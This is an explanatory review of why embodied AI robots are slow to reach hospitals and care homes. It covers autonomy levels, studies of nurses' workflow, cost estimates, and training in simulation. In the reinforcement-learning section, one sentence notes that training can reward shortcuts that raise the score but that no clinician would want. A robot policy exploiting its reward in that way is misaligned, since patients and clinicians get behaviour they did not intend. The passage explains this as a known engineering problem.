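# Barriers to deploying embodied AI robots in clinical settings

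## Robots in care today and the steps to wider use

Medical robots do some of the physical work of health care. Some hold instruments inside a patient's abdomen, some carry medicines along corridors, and others move a patient's legs after a stroke or keep an older person company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell in the United States, authorised the first one in the 1990s, according to its report *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). Some newer robots use software that learns from data and works out some of their movements itself. *From Screens to Scenes* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering 35 healthcare tasks, counted nearly seven times as many publications on this kind of software in 2024 as in 2019, but few of the resulting machines work in ordinary hospitals or homes.

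### Basic terms

An embodied AI robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them physically, with learned software making at least some of the decisions. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera software has learned to recognise a sock and steer round it. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses does not qualify, because it cannot move anything. *Towards Next-Generation Healthcare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes embodied AI as a closed loop in which the machine perceives, decides and acts, then perceives what its action has changed. This loop makes errors more dangerous. A doctor can check a misread scan before acting on it, but a moving robot arm that misreads a camera image may make a wrong movement within a fraction of a second.

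The policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The vacuum cleaner's policy takes a camera image and outputs a speed for each wheel, many times a second. Engineers often train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward (for example, points for each square metre cleaned, minus points for each collision). The main alternative is imitation learning, in which the program learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations.

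A simulation is a computer model of the robot, the room and, in medicine, the patient, in which engineers can train or test a policy. The makers of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could let a virtual cleaner run into the furniture in a virtual flat a hundred thousand times without damaging anything. The real machine may then perform worse than the virtual one, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap, perhaps because real carpet grips the wheels harder than the model assumed.

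A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, conditions and scoring rules for comparing robots or policies. In the official fuel-economy test for cars, for example, every model runs through the same driving cycle, so a buyer can compare two cars that nobody has driven side by side. But fuel consumption on the road differs from the official figure, and a robot's performance in clinical use can likewise differ from its score on a medical benchmark.

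### Who moves the robot, and who decides

The word "robot" covers both machines that a person controls and machines that choose their own movements. In *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, Prat, Francos and colleagues (2026) distinguish conventional robots, which translate human commands into precise actions, from autonomous ones, which combine perception with decisions about the individual patient and adjust as they work.

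Most surgical robots are conventional machines, teleoperated by a person who controls every movement through a console. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* calls such a device "not actually a robot" because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control.

A robot can also move without anyone steering it and still decide very little. Hospitals use ultraviolet robots to disinfect rooms, and *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ait Ameur, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes the routine. Staff clean the room by hand, clear and seal it, and start the robot remotely. The robot then runs alone for 20 to 25 minutes, but people have already made nearly every important choice. In shared control, by contrast, a clinician and a policy each control part of the same movement or task. The TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery, is a version without any learning that is already on sale.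 It corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand.

### What is in use and what is not

Robots are used far more in surgery than in any other area of care. The surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional view and moves three or four mechanical arms at the bedside, often to remove a gallbladder, womb or prostate. Intuitive, which makes the market-leading da Vinci system, reported over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, up 18% on the year before, according to *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a guide to device regulation. The latest da Vinci lets the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces and, by Intuitive's account, has more than 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier model (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). The surgeon still controls the camera and every instrument. Autonomous surgery on soft tissue remains in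 the laboratory, where one robot has carried out the main steps of gallbladder removal on organs outside the body.

Elsewhere in the hospital, robots do best where they and people work separately. One private outpatient pharmacy in Saudi Arabia put a dispensing robot in a secured area while its pharmacists talked to patients. Ait Ameur and colleagues report a 53% fall in waiting times, a 33% rise in pharmacists' productivity and no dispensing errors, though at a single site where the robot did not share its space with people. Delivery robots, such as the well-known Moxi, have a harder job because they must carry meals, supplies and samples through corridors full of beds and people. Researchers who observed couriers working for a hospital kitchen found that cooperation meant adapting to work that kept changing, and concluded that such robots change the organisation around them.

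Rehabilitation clinics use gait trainers, which guide a patient's legs through a walking pattern, and exoskeletons, powered frames that the patient wears. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, lists both among the established kinds of medical robot and notes that medical robots range from fully remote-controlled to fully autonomous. A buyer can therefore infer little about a gait trainer's autonomy from its product category. Prat and colleagues describe a more ambitious kind of rehabilitation robot that adjusts the exercise to subtle signs of pain as well as to what the patient says.

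Much of the research on embodied AI in healthcare concerns older people, but little of it involves physical help. Shu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Intelligence Applications in Healthcare Populations*, found 83 studies, 45 of them aimed at older adults. Of the 83, 27 took place in homes, 22 in care homes, 23 in laboratories and 11 in hospitals, and 33 tested characters with only a virtual body. Most of the physical machines were humanoid or animal-shaped. Only 6 studies dealt with physiological health; nearly all the others concerned health education, managing one's own health, or mental health. The 22 randomised trials reported benefits, but Shu and colleagues did not formally appraise the quality of the studies. The number of studies is also a poor guide to how many robots care homes use. Liu and colleagues add that most companion robots only react to people and do not anticipate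 their needs.

Robots that help with lifting also exist. Ait Ameur and colleagues report that one system that helps nurses handle patients cut the nurses' maximum force by 51% and the twisting of their trunks by 87%. These measures of strain on the nurse's back don't show whether the patient was more comfortable or whether the ward saved time.

Beyond these uses, most learned behaviour is still being tested in prototypes and pilots. Researchers have built robots that scan patients with ultrasound and use reinforcement learning to choose the probe's path and pressure. In a small pilot trial, adults with obesity who received nutrition counselling from a humanoid robot lost about as much weight as those counselled by clinicians. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most autonomous and semi-autonomous systems still work in narrow settings, rely on fixed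 behaviours or need close control by a clinician.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers and surgeons grade robots from 0 to 5 by how much of a task the robot decides and does without a person. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) attributes the scale to Yang and colleagues. Definitions differ slightly between authors, and the table shows what they have in common.

| Level | What the robot does | Clinical example |
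|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing on its own | An ordinary keyhole instrument, which moves only as the surgeon's hand moves it |
| 1: robot assistance | Steadies, guides or limits a movement that the clinician controls throughout | The da Vinci system |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a set task that the clinician has specified | The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet according to the surgeon's treatment map |
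| 3: conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and acts on it once the clinician approves | The iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which proposes where to take prostate biopsies and positions the needle guide |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes and revises its own plan during the procedure, under supervision | No agreed example; some surgeons name laser eye surgery |
| 5: full autonomy | Does everything without a clinician | No surgical robot; the nearest device is the cardiac pacemaker |

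Dental implant robots show the step from level 1 to level 2 in one type of operation. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes level 1 systems in which the dentist holds the handpiece while the robot arm steadies it and restricts where it can go. In a level 2 system, the arm drills the bone according to the plan while the dentist watches.

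### The surgical robots on the US market

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, set out to grade the autonomy of every surgical robot that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They downloaded the records of two FDA clearance databases from January 2015 onwards and ran a keyword search of a third database, which identifies individual devices. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. The team reviewed 6,445 full reports and identified 49 distinct robots. The FDA had first cleared 15 of these before 2015 and had since cleared them again for new capabilities.

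Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at level 1, 4 (8%) at level 2 and 3 (6%) at level 3. None reached level 4 or 5. Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but the clearance dates seem to support this only weakly. All three level 3 robots were first cleared in 2015 or earlier. The more recent change is at level 2, where three of the four robots date from 2017 or later.

FDA documents mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as steering the camera and measuring distances. Manufacturers advertised it for three more, including the ARTAS iX, a level 3 hair-transplant robot that its maker says recognises individual follicles and adjusts when the patient moves. Most of the 49 are therefore not embodied AI robots. A high level of autonomy does not imply machine learning either. The TSolution One, for example, mills bone at level 3, but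 neither its FDA documents nor its marketing mentions machine learning. Only 19 of the 49 came with data from clinical testing, including all three level 3 robots.

New robotic systems have been authorised since December 2023, when Lee and colleagues last searched. One is Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, a surgical robot built into the operating table, whose authorisation was reported in July by BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). The surgeon works from a console, according to Kelly (2026) in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems in total, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, an account of the agency's December 2026 workshop by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. That count may use a different definition of a robot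 from Lee and colleagues' 49, so the difference between the two is not a reliable measure of growth. Reviews in 2026, among them *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, still quote the 86% and 6% figures, which are best treated as historical. In September 2026, Prat and colleagues still placed no commercial surgical robot at level 4 or 5.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) dispute that last point in *Surgery 4.0*, arguing that level 4 has been ordinary practice for years. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In orthopaedics, the surgeon validates a plan and registers the patient's anatomy, and a robot mills the cavity for the implant. Gumbs and colleagues put both at level 4. They put pacemakers at level 5 "in all but name", because a pacemaker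 senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. Lee and colleagues, however, put bone milling at level 3.

The disagreement is mostly about what to grade. Gumbs and colleagues grade by whether the machine or the surgeon's hand carries out the step that alters tissue, and they acknowledge that the autonomy in their surgical examples may be programmed rather than learned. Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the plan, and by that criterion a laser that executes the surgeon's settings would probably be level 2. Even the da Vinci's level is debatable, since the SIMMILR-4 study of liver surgery (2025) rates its coordinated table movement and its stapler above level 1.

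For robots with learned software, it seems more useful to ask who makes the plan. Engineers can check a fixed sequence before the operation, but it is much harder to check a decision that a learned policy will make partway through. A hospital comparing two products would still benefit from asking about each function separately and not treating the autonomy level as a measure of danger, because risk depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues point out.

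### Three barriers and the order of the work

The first barrier is fitting robots into clinical work. Staff work in a particular order, with handovers, interruptions and exceptions, and a robot that performs its own task well can still disrupt that workflow. Wu and colleagues find that developers often evaluate robots on isolated technical measures and neglect the workflow and the people in it.

The second barrier is that robots perform worse outside simulation. Liu and colleagues report that developers typically build embodied AI on simulation platforms that often reproduce real surroundings inaccurately. Collecting real data instead is difficult in medicine because of privacy rules and the complexity of clinical work.

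The third barrier is the lack of standardised benchmarks, which Liu and colleagues call a critical challenge. Without them, a hospital has little basis for comparing developers' success rates. These barriers reflect reviewers' judgements about the whole field, and studies of particular robots are needed to measure how much each one hinders deployment in practice.

Taking a robot from an idea to routine use involves roughly the following steps, though developers often have to go back and repeat one:

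1. Choose a task and study the work around it.
2. Build a simulated patient and train a policy on it.
3. Measure how much performance the policy loses on real hardware.
4. Compare the robot with others on existing benchmarks, and find out what those benchmarks leave out.
5. Test it on phantoms (artificial body parts or vessels), then on animal tissue and live animals.
6. Run trials to find out whether patients benefit.
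7. Meet the technical standards and obtain regulatory approval.
8. Put the robot to work in a hospital, among staff who have other things to do.
9. Adapt it to care homes and private homes, where there may be no technician nearby.
10. Monitor it after installation, since the software, the building and the patients will all change.

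## Choosing a task and studying the work around it

Before anyone builds or buys a robot, a hospital can learn a lot about whether it will fit, mostly by watching the people who do the work now. Written procedures leave out problems such as a disorganized storeroom or a corner of the ward where the Wi-Fi drops. Either can cause a robot that did well in a laboratory to fail.

### Watching nurses at work

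In *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026) observed nurses at a large academic medical centre in New England to identify barriers to using robots there. An engineer on the team followed nurses, shift leaders and care technicians for 53 hours over 16 sessions in the emergency department, intensive care, a general ward, and the area where patients prepare for surgery and wake up afterwards. Between patients, the engineer asked staff to think aloud about what they were doing and why. The team returned to each unit until further sessions produced no new barriers.

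The researchers had also planned to study robots in use and opportunities for new ones, but they saw few robots and many obstacles, so they narrowed the study to the obstacles.

The team organised the field notes using a PETT scan, a checklist with four headings: people, environment, tools and tasks. The scan is part of the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, a set of methods that treats a ward as a system whose parts affect one another. Under each heading, the person doing the scan writes down what hinders the work and, in the full version, what helps it. Without the headings, an engineer might measure the doorways but never ask about missed lunch breaks. The New England scan includes missed breaks because staff who haven't eaten have less energy for everything else, including new machines.

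Three researchers coded the notes separately, without fixed categories, and then sorted the codes under the four headings. They identified 78 barriers in 20 themes: seven about people, four about the environment, four about tools and five about tasks.

The field notes are probably more useful to a designer than the totals. One patient asked for a walker and an escort to the toilet, then halfway there wanted a wheelchair instead. A robot walking beside that patient would have to notice the change of mind and keep the patient upright while getting a wheelchair.

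The emergency department spent $23,000 tethering its cables so that nurses would stop carrying them off. After about 14 days, someone had cut many of them loose with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their own patient first, even when this makes things harder for other nurses. If several units share one robot, staff will probably claim its charger, trays and time for their own patients too.

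In the same department, the Wi-Fi did not reach the corners, and staff kept a "Downtime Cabinet" of paper forms for when the computers failed. A robot whose software runs on a remote server has no equivalent backup. The department's new defibrillator had a cable that fitted the sockets of other devices there but did not work in them. The engineer also noted a full rubbish bag in a doorway and gloves on the floor. The units had quite different layouts (one was a long corridor, one was U-shaped and one was spread over two floors), so a robot that can navigate one unit may not be able to navigate another.

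Georgadarellis and colleagues conclude that today's robots suit background work best. Bedside work involves frequent interruptions and shifting priorities, which robots cannot yet sense or interpret reliably.

That conclusion comes from day shifts at one hospital and doesn't cover children or psychiatric patients. Unit managers helped choose whom the engineer followed, and nobody asked patients for their views. A bigger weakness is that the team had very few robots to observe, so it mostly inferred the barriers from the trouble nurses had with scanners, cables and cupboards. A robot might avoid some of these problems and run into others. The figure of 78 counts kinds of barrier and doesn't measure how often each one occurs or how much harm it does.

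A hospital can run the same scan for a single product. In *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* (2026), researchers at Asan Medical Center, a 2,764-bed hospital, used the four headings to ask staff what would change if a program that recommends blood orders were added to the existing records system. A hospital would need to do the same for a robot, with more attention to the building's layout, including its doorways.

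### Two tasks taken apart

Starting an intravenous line, the thin tube that carries fluids or drugs into a vein, is routine work in the recovery area. In one field note, Georgadarellis and colleagues list the actions a nurse took to do this. They give only the actions, but the demands on a robot can be inferred from what each one involves.

| Nurse's action | What a robot would need to do |
|---|---|
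| Put on gloves | Keep its grippers clean between patients |
| Apply the tourniquet | Wrap a band round an arm with two hands, tight enough to make the vein swell |
| Assemble syringe and needle | Line up small parts without touching the sterile surfaces |
| Open the gauze and the swab | Peel thin packaging apart and keep hold of the contents |
| Swab the patient | Press lightly on soft skin and cover the whole area |
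| Check the patient's anatomy | Find a usable vein, by sight and touch, in an arm unlike the last one |
| Dry the skin by waving hands | Judge when the skin is dry and avoid touching it again |
| Insert the needle | Enter the vein at the right angle and depth, and react at once if the patient flinches |
| Remove the tourniquet | Free the band with one hand while the needle stays still |

Many of these steps need two hands, and some need a sense of touch. A failed insertion means another puncture. The list also leaves out securing the line, throwing away the needle, and talking to a nervous patient.

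Fetching supplies can also go wrong, though it looks much easier. In the same study, a nurse went to a supply closet for a stopcock, a small valve for intravenous tubing, but did not find one after searching for 5 to 10 minutes. The nurse planned to take one out of another product instead. The errand breaks down roughly as follows.

| Step | What a robot would need to do |
|---|---|
| Take the request | Match the nurse's word for the item to the stock system's, when staff use different names and some labels read only "A1A1" |
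| Go to the storeroom | Steer round beds, people and the rubbish bag in the doorway |
| Find the item | Tell it from similar packets, or report that it is missing |
| Pick it up | Grasp a small packet, or carry a drawer that a person has filled |
| Come back | Keep working, or stop safely, where the Wi-Fi drops |
| Hand it over | Wait at an agreed place and let the nurse know |

Fetching is a better first task for a robot than inserting an intravenous line, mainly because a failure is less likely to harm the patient. A delivery robot can stop at almost any point and leave the patient no worse off, provided that nobody needs the item urgently, but a robot with a needle halfway into a vein can't. A person can also do the hardest steps of a delivery by loading the drawer, so that the robot only has to drive. This doesn't work for the intravenous line, because a nurse who has prepared the arm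 and found the vein has already done most of the job.

But the nurse with the stopcock lost those minutes searching, so a robot that only carries things would not have saved that time. Better labels might have saved it for far less money.

### Criteria for a first task

Kim (2026), in *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics*, sorts nursing tasks by how much a robot may do without a nurse. A robot may carry supplies between a storeroom and the nurses' station on its own, but a nurse has to confirm before it delivers something to a particular patient's room. It may give physical help, such as repositioning a patient, only after a series of tests that nurses oversee. People permanently keep responsibility for giving medication, making clinical decisions and doing anything invasive, including intravenous lines. Kim built this scheme from the literature and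 presents it as a hypothesis, which nobody has yet tested on a ward.

The scheme is mostly about risk. A buyer also needs to know whether the task is worth handing over, and the New England notes suggest some further questions:

- Does the robot touch the patient or anything sterile?
- If it stops halfway, is the patient worse off than before it started?
- How often does the task change while it is under way?
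- Who would notice a failure, and how soon?
- What does the robot rely on that already works badly, such as the network or the labels?
- How long does the task take now, and does that time come in one block or in scraps?
- Would a cheaper change solve the same problem?

The answers will differ between wards in the same building, so somebody has to go and look.

### What staff expect

A hospital can easily ask its staff which tasks they would hand over to a robot. In *Clinicians' Perceptions and Potential Applications of Robotics for Task Automation* (2025), researchers showed 15 intensive care clinicians a list of 19 tasks that robots perform in health care, let them add others, and asked each to rank the seven best suited to a robot. Priorities differed between professions, so a hospital that asks only its doctors may buy a robot for a task that its nurses don't need help with.

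Tan, Chan and Taye (2026), in *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, interviewed 16 ward nurses at a Singapore hospital that had tried robots only in small pilots. The nurses hoped for help with lifting, turning and moving patients, and with small requests such as a glass of water. They wanted people, not robots, to provide comfort and counselling. One wondered whether a robot would be "a helping hand or extra workload for us", and another thought an expensive robot that did very little would be unsustainable. All 16 were 32 or younger, and more senior nurses might have raised other worries.

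Tan and colleagues advise hospitals to map the workflow before buying anything and to decide in advance what to measure, such as the time nurses spend on routine tasks or how often the robot is out of service. This seems right, and it is easy to leave too late, because a hospital can't time the old way of working once the robot has arrived.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 nursing assistants at five care homes in Chengdu, China, for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*. Some wanted a robot to follow residents who might fall, or to check on sleeping residents at night without waking them. Others wanted it to sort medicines, lift people between bed and wheelchair, or answer confused residents who keep asking the same question. One assistant had fallen while moving a heavy resident, who fell too.

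Their fears were just as specific. One assistant described a man who says "sit down" when he wants to stand up, and pictured a robot breaking a leg that would not bend while pulling trousers onto it. The same assistant, who looked after seven or eight residents, expected management to add more once a robot arrived and asked what would happen to the pay. Another asked who would be at fault if the robot detected danger but raised no alarm. Their suggestions for where to begin included simple supporting tasks that involve no direct contact with residents.

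According to the study, only 4 of the 31 assistants had used a care robot, while 12 had seen one working and 15 knew of them only from the news or social media. One assistant had watched a video of a robot hitting an older person and could not tell whether it was real. The interviews are good evidence about care work, which the assistants know well, but they can't show how a robot would behave in it. An and colleagues call the accounts anticipatory. Only five of the 18 facilities they invited took part.

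Staff most want help with tasks that are harder for robots. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies. In nine of them, staff asked for help with physically demanding care such as lifting, bathing and toileting, which involves close contact with frail people. Handing this care to a robot might have drawbacks even if the robot did it safely, because staff in one of the studies used bath time to look for damaged skin and to get to know the resident.

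### Humanoids in the operating room, by stages

Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, also propose starting with low-risk work, but with a much more ambitious machine. They would bring humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, into operating rooms in stages. A humanoid would first have to pass laboratory tests of basic skills such as recognising, grasping and handing over objects. It would then have to show those skills in varied surroundings, including simulations and perhaps homes, and rehearse in a realistic operating room with no patient.

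Stage 1 in a real hospital would consist of chores such as cleaning and preparing the room between operations. In stage 2, the humanoid would take on parts of two nursing roles. The circulating nurse fetches supplies and runs equipment outside the sterile area, and the scrub nurse hands instruments to the surgeon. The robot would not perform surgery until it had succeeded at every earlier stage. This caution seems justified because, according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), no humanoid has yet shown, in a clinical setting, the stability, precision and safety that surgery would require.

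The argument for humanoid robots is that operating rooms are built for people. A machine with arms and legs could in principle use the existing drawers, carts and touchscreens, and switch between chores. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) recommends humanoids for logistics and room turnover, and specialised robots for surgery.

Kernbach and colleagues acknowledge that humanoids still often lose their balance and that operating rooms are cramped and full of cables. Wheeled robots are more stable, and robots built for one task may at first be cheaper and less risky. They also acknowledge that no meaningful studies yet show that humanoids are safe or improve surgical results.

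Kernbach and colleagues' plan is less convincing where it treats homes and elder care as lower-stakes places to gather experience. The stakes there may not be low at all if the robot can fall over. One of the Chengdu assistants said that older people react slowly and may be unable to get out of the way.

Even the chores are currently hard for robots. In *ActOR* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid had to find a bottle in a mock operating room and put it in a biohazard bin. A wall camera gave the robot a view of the whole room, and a large language model chose which pre-programmed skill to use next, such as walking, picking up or putting down. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. In five of the six failures, the vision software missed the bottle or misidentified it. In the sixth, the robot failed twice to grasp it.

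These conditions were easy. No one was in the room, the bottle and the bin were within the robot's reach, and the time limit was half an hour. The robot still failed six times in 20, so someone would have to check the room afterwards, and a person can throw away a bottle in seconds. Zhang and colleagues add that overheating motors and imprecise hands limit the robot to fairly large objects.

### Whether an easy task can pay for the robot

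A task that is safe enough to give a robot first may save too little to cover the cost of the machine. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* (Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best numbers for judging this. The researchers observed a geriatric ward and a surgical ward in rural Bavaria for a week each, following one randomly chosen nurse per day shift and timing everything the nurse carried. They recorded 1,830 trips, or about 65 per shift. Half of the trips took less than 42 seconds, including interruptions, and nurses carried the item by hand 77% of the time. Excluding interruptions and preparation, the carrying took 24.73 hours in total, or roughly 53 minutes per nurse per shift.

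Saving 53 minutes would be worthwhile, but that time is spread over dozens of short walks. Calling a robot, loading it and waiting for it could easily take a nurse longer than a 42-second walk.

Carrying meals and drinks costs the most. Sommer and colleagues estimate that it takes about €9,596 of nurses' time a year across the two wards, enough to pay back a €5,000 robot within a year. This assumes that the robot takes over every one of these trips, which they concede may be too simple, and they note that little is known about how long such robots last when staff keep disinfecting them. The estimate also counts time saved as money saved. By the same figures, these trips take each nurse about ten minutes per shift, and saving ten minutes doesn't lower a ward's wage bill. The nurses could spend that time with patients, which would be a real benefit but would not recover the price of the robot.

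The same difficulty arises with preparing operating rooms, the main stage 1 chore. Dexter, Abouleish and Epstein (2003), in *Use of operating room information system data to predict the impact*, devised a way for hospitals to calculate from their own records how much faster turnover would reduce staffing costs. At four academic hospitals, cutting the average turnover time by 3 to 9 minutes would have reduced those costs by 0.8% to 1.8%. Most of the saving would come from allocating less operating room time to surgeons, so a hospital that didn't change its schedule would save little. The figures are old, and staff shortages may have made each minute more valuable since, but a hospital can repeat the calculation with its own data before it talks to a manufacturer.

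The usual argument for humanoids is that one robot could do many chores. In Tech Briefs' *Humanoid Robots in the Operating Room*, the roboticist Michael Yip argues that nobody can justify a special-purpose robot for every new task, so a general-purpose humanoid makes the most sense in the long run. Some humanoids already sell for as little as $16,000, though Kernbach and colleagues doubt that this price reflects the cost of using one reliably. The argument also depends on the robot being good at many tasks, and the humanoid in the mock operating room can so far only pick objects up and put them down.

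For now, a hospital that starts with an easy task is mostly paying for experience and should probably budget on that basis. It can improve its chances of saving time by looking for long trips, where a robot saves several minutes at once, but there may not be many. On the Bavarian wards, lab samples took longer to deliver than most other items, but the observed nurses carried only about ten of them in the whole study.

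## Building a simulated patient and training a robot on it

After choosing a task, developers usually train the robot in simulation, because a policy that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes first. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) presented *Assistive Gym*, a free simulator for care tasks such as feeding and bed bathing. They point out that a virtual robot can't hurt anyone and that a computer can run thousands of trials in a few hours on simulated people of many shapes and abilities. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *RCareWorld*, add that real robots are expensive and that few engineers have access to people with limited mobility. Developers can also simulate a rare event, such as a dropped needle, as often as training requires.

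### What the simulation has to contain

The robot is usually the easiest part to model because engineers know its dimensions and the strength of its motors. The program also has to simulate the robot's sensor readings, such as camera images and the force on the gripper.

The patient is harder to simulate. Assistive Gym models a person as a set of rigid parts with 40 movable joints. At the start of each trial, it randomly picks one of three impairments: a tremor of up to 20 degrees either way, muscles with 25% to 100% of normal strength, or joints with 50% to 100% of their normal range. It also rules out arm postures that a real shoulder and elbow could not reach together.

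RCareWorld bases its virtual patients on clinical data from six people with conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy. It can give a body muscles, or soft flesh that yields when a sponge presses on it. Adding muscles slows the program only slightly, from 507 to 447 frames per second, but adding soft flesh slows it to 87.

Surgical simulators face the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. The finite element method divides tissue into small blocks and calculates the forces between them, which is accurate but slow. Position-based dynamics treats tissue as particles and moves them directly to preserve particle spacing and tissue volume. This is fast enough for training, but *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* warns that it can't reproduce the mechanics of living tissue, which has a blood supply and resists deformation more in some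 directions than in others. Position-based dynamics can also break down numerically. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (2026) switched to another method for this reason.

Simulating dressing requires simulated cloth, and simulating drinking requires a simulated liquid, which Assistive Gym approximates with small spheres. A delivery robot would also need simulated people walking by, which none of the care tasks in Assistive Gym or RCareWorld include.

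### Reinforcement learning, step by step

For reinforcement learning, the developer has to define a state, an action and a reward. In Assistive Gym's feeding task, the state includes the position of the gripper, the angles of the arm's seven joints, the force on the spoon and the position of the person's head. An action is a small change in each joint angle. The program calculates the reward after every action. The reward rises when the spoon gets closer to the mouth and when food enters the mouth. It falls when the robot moves fast, spills food or presses near the mouth with more than 10 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

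Training searches for the policy, written π, that maximises the expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the next, and so on. E means the average over many trials. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and 30 decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for 74% of its value and a reward ten seconds away for only 5%. A policy rewarded only at the end of a long task would learn very slowly, so developers add smaller rewards along the way.

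The training itself is a loop:

1. An untrained policy, usually a neural network with random settings, acts in hundreds or thousands of copies of the simulated room at once.
2. The program records every state, action and reward.
3. It works out which actions led to more reward than expected and adjusts the network to make them more likely.
4. The new policy goes back into the simulated rooms, and the loop repeats until the reward stops rising.

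A widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each adjustment so that one lucky batch of trials can't distort the policy.

Writing the reward often causes problems, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises it, including shortcuts that no clinician would want. The simulated person's behaviour is another common problem. Erickson and colleagues trained the simulated person and the robot together towards the same goal, which raised task success by 30.4% on average, but real patients may not move so helpfully. In *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), eight people took the simulated patient's place in virtual reality and exposed significant faults in Assistive Gym's original policies that the developers had not expected.

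### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning needs no reward. The developer records the action a demonstrator took in each state, then trains the network to output the same action in that state. The simplest form of training minimises the average squared difference between the network's actions and the demonstrator's.

The demonstrator can be a person operating a robot, a caregiver at work or a program. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) describes a way to record the motion, hand shape, contact and force of people bathing others. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn a written request, such as scratching someone's right forearm, into a simulated room, a person and a robot movement. For each of two tasks, they generated 1,000 demonstrations across 100 bodies and trained a policy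 to predict the robot's next movement from a three-dimensional image of the person.

Wang and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot with 12 volunteers aged 18 to 35, with no further training. The robot wiped off 80% of the markers on the volunteers' backs and legs, and touched 79% of those on their forearms. When volunteers deliberately moved the arm, the robot touched 63% of the forearm markers, compared with 92% in the equivalent simulation. The researchers had not included moving people in the training data, and simulating soft bodies would have exceeded their computing budget.

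A policy trained this way can fail when a small error leads to a situation that no demonstration covered, which is more likely in long tasks. In *ORBIT-Surgical*, Yu, Moghani and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,000 simulated demonstrations of one surgical gripper passing a needle to another. A single policy trained on all of them never succeeded. When the team split the task into three stages with a policy for each, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 simulated trials.

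Developers can combine the two methods. NVIDIA's *Rheo Workflow*, part of its Isaac for Healthcare collection, is a set of tools for simulating hospital rooms. A person first uses a keyboard or virtual reality headset to guide a simulated humanoid through a task. For tasks such as moving a surgical tray, software generates more examples from the recordings. The developer uses this data to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Reinforcement learning then improves the model's performance on precise tasks, such as assembling a trocar, the tube through which keyhole surgery instruments enter the body.

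### Training on many versions of the world

A policy trained in one simulated room may depend on details of that room. Domain randomisation means training the policy on many random versions of the simulated world instead:

maximise over π: E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn at random from p(ξ)

The symbol ξ stands for one complete set of simulator settings, such as the patient's weight, the friction of the sheets and the lighting. The developer chooses the distribution p(ξ), which specifies the range of settings and how often each comes up, and the program draws a new set from it for each trial. J(π, ξ) is the expected discounted reward defined earlier, under settings ξ. If the range is wide enough, it may cover the conditions in the real room.

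Rheo's published results show how poorly a policy can work in new surroundings without such variety. A policy for picking up a surgical tray and placing it on a cart succeeded in 64% of about 200 attempts in its original scene. Success fell to 31% when the floor, walls and shelf had new textures, and to zero in a different operating room. NVIDIA then used a video-generating model to add other surroundings to the training data. Success was about the same in the original scene (60%) but rose to 49% with the new textures and 30% in the other operating room. All of these attempts were simulated.

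Randomisation can vary only what the simulator contains, so varying the lighting will not prepare a policy for bleeding if the simulator has no blood. How much of its performance a policy keeps on real hardware also differs widely between tasks, as tests of robots that retract tissue or steer guidewires have shown.

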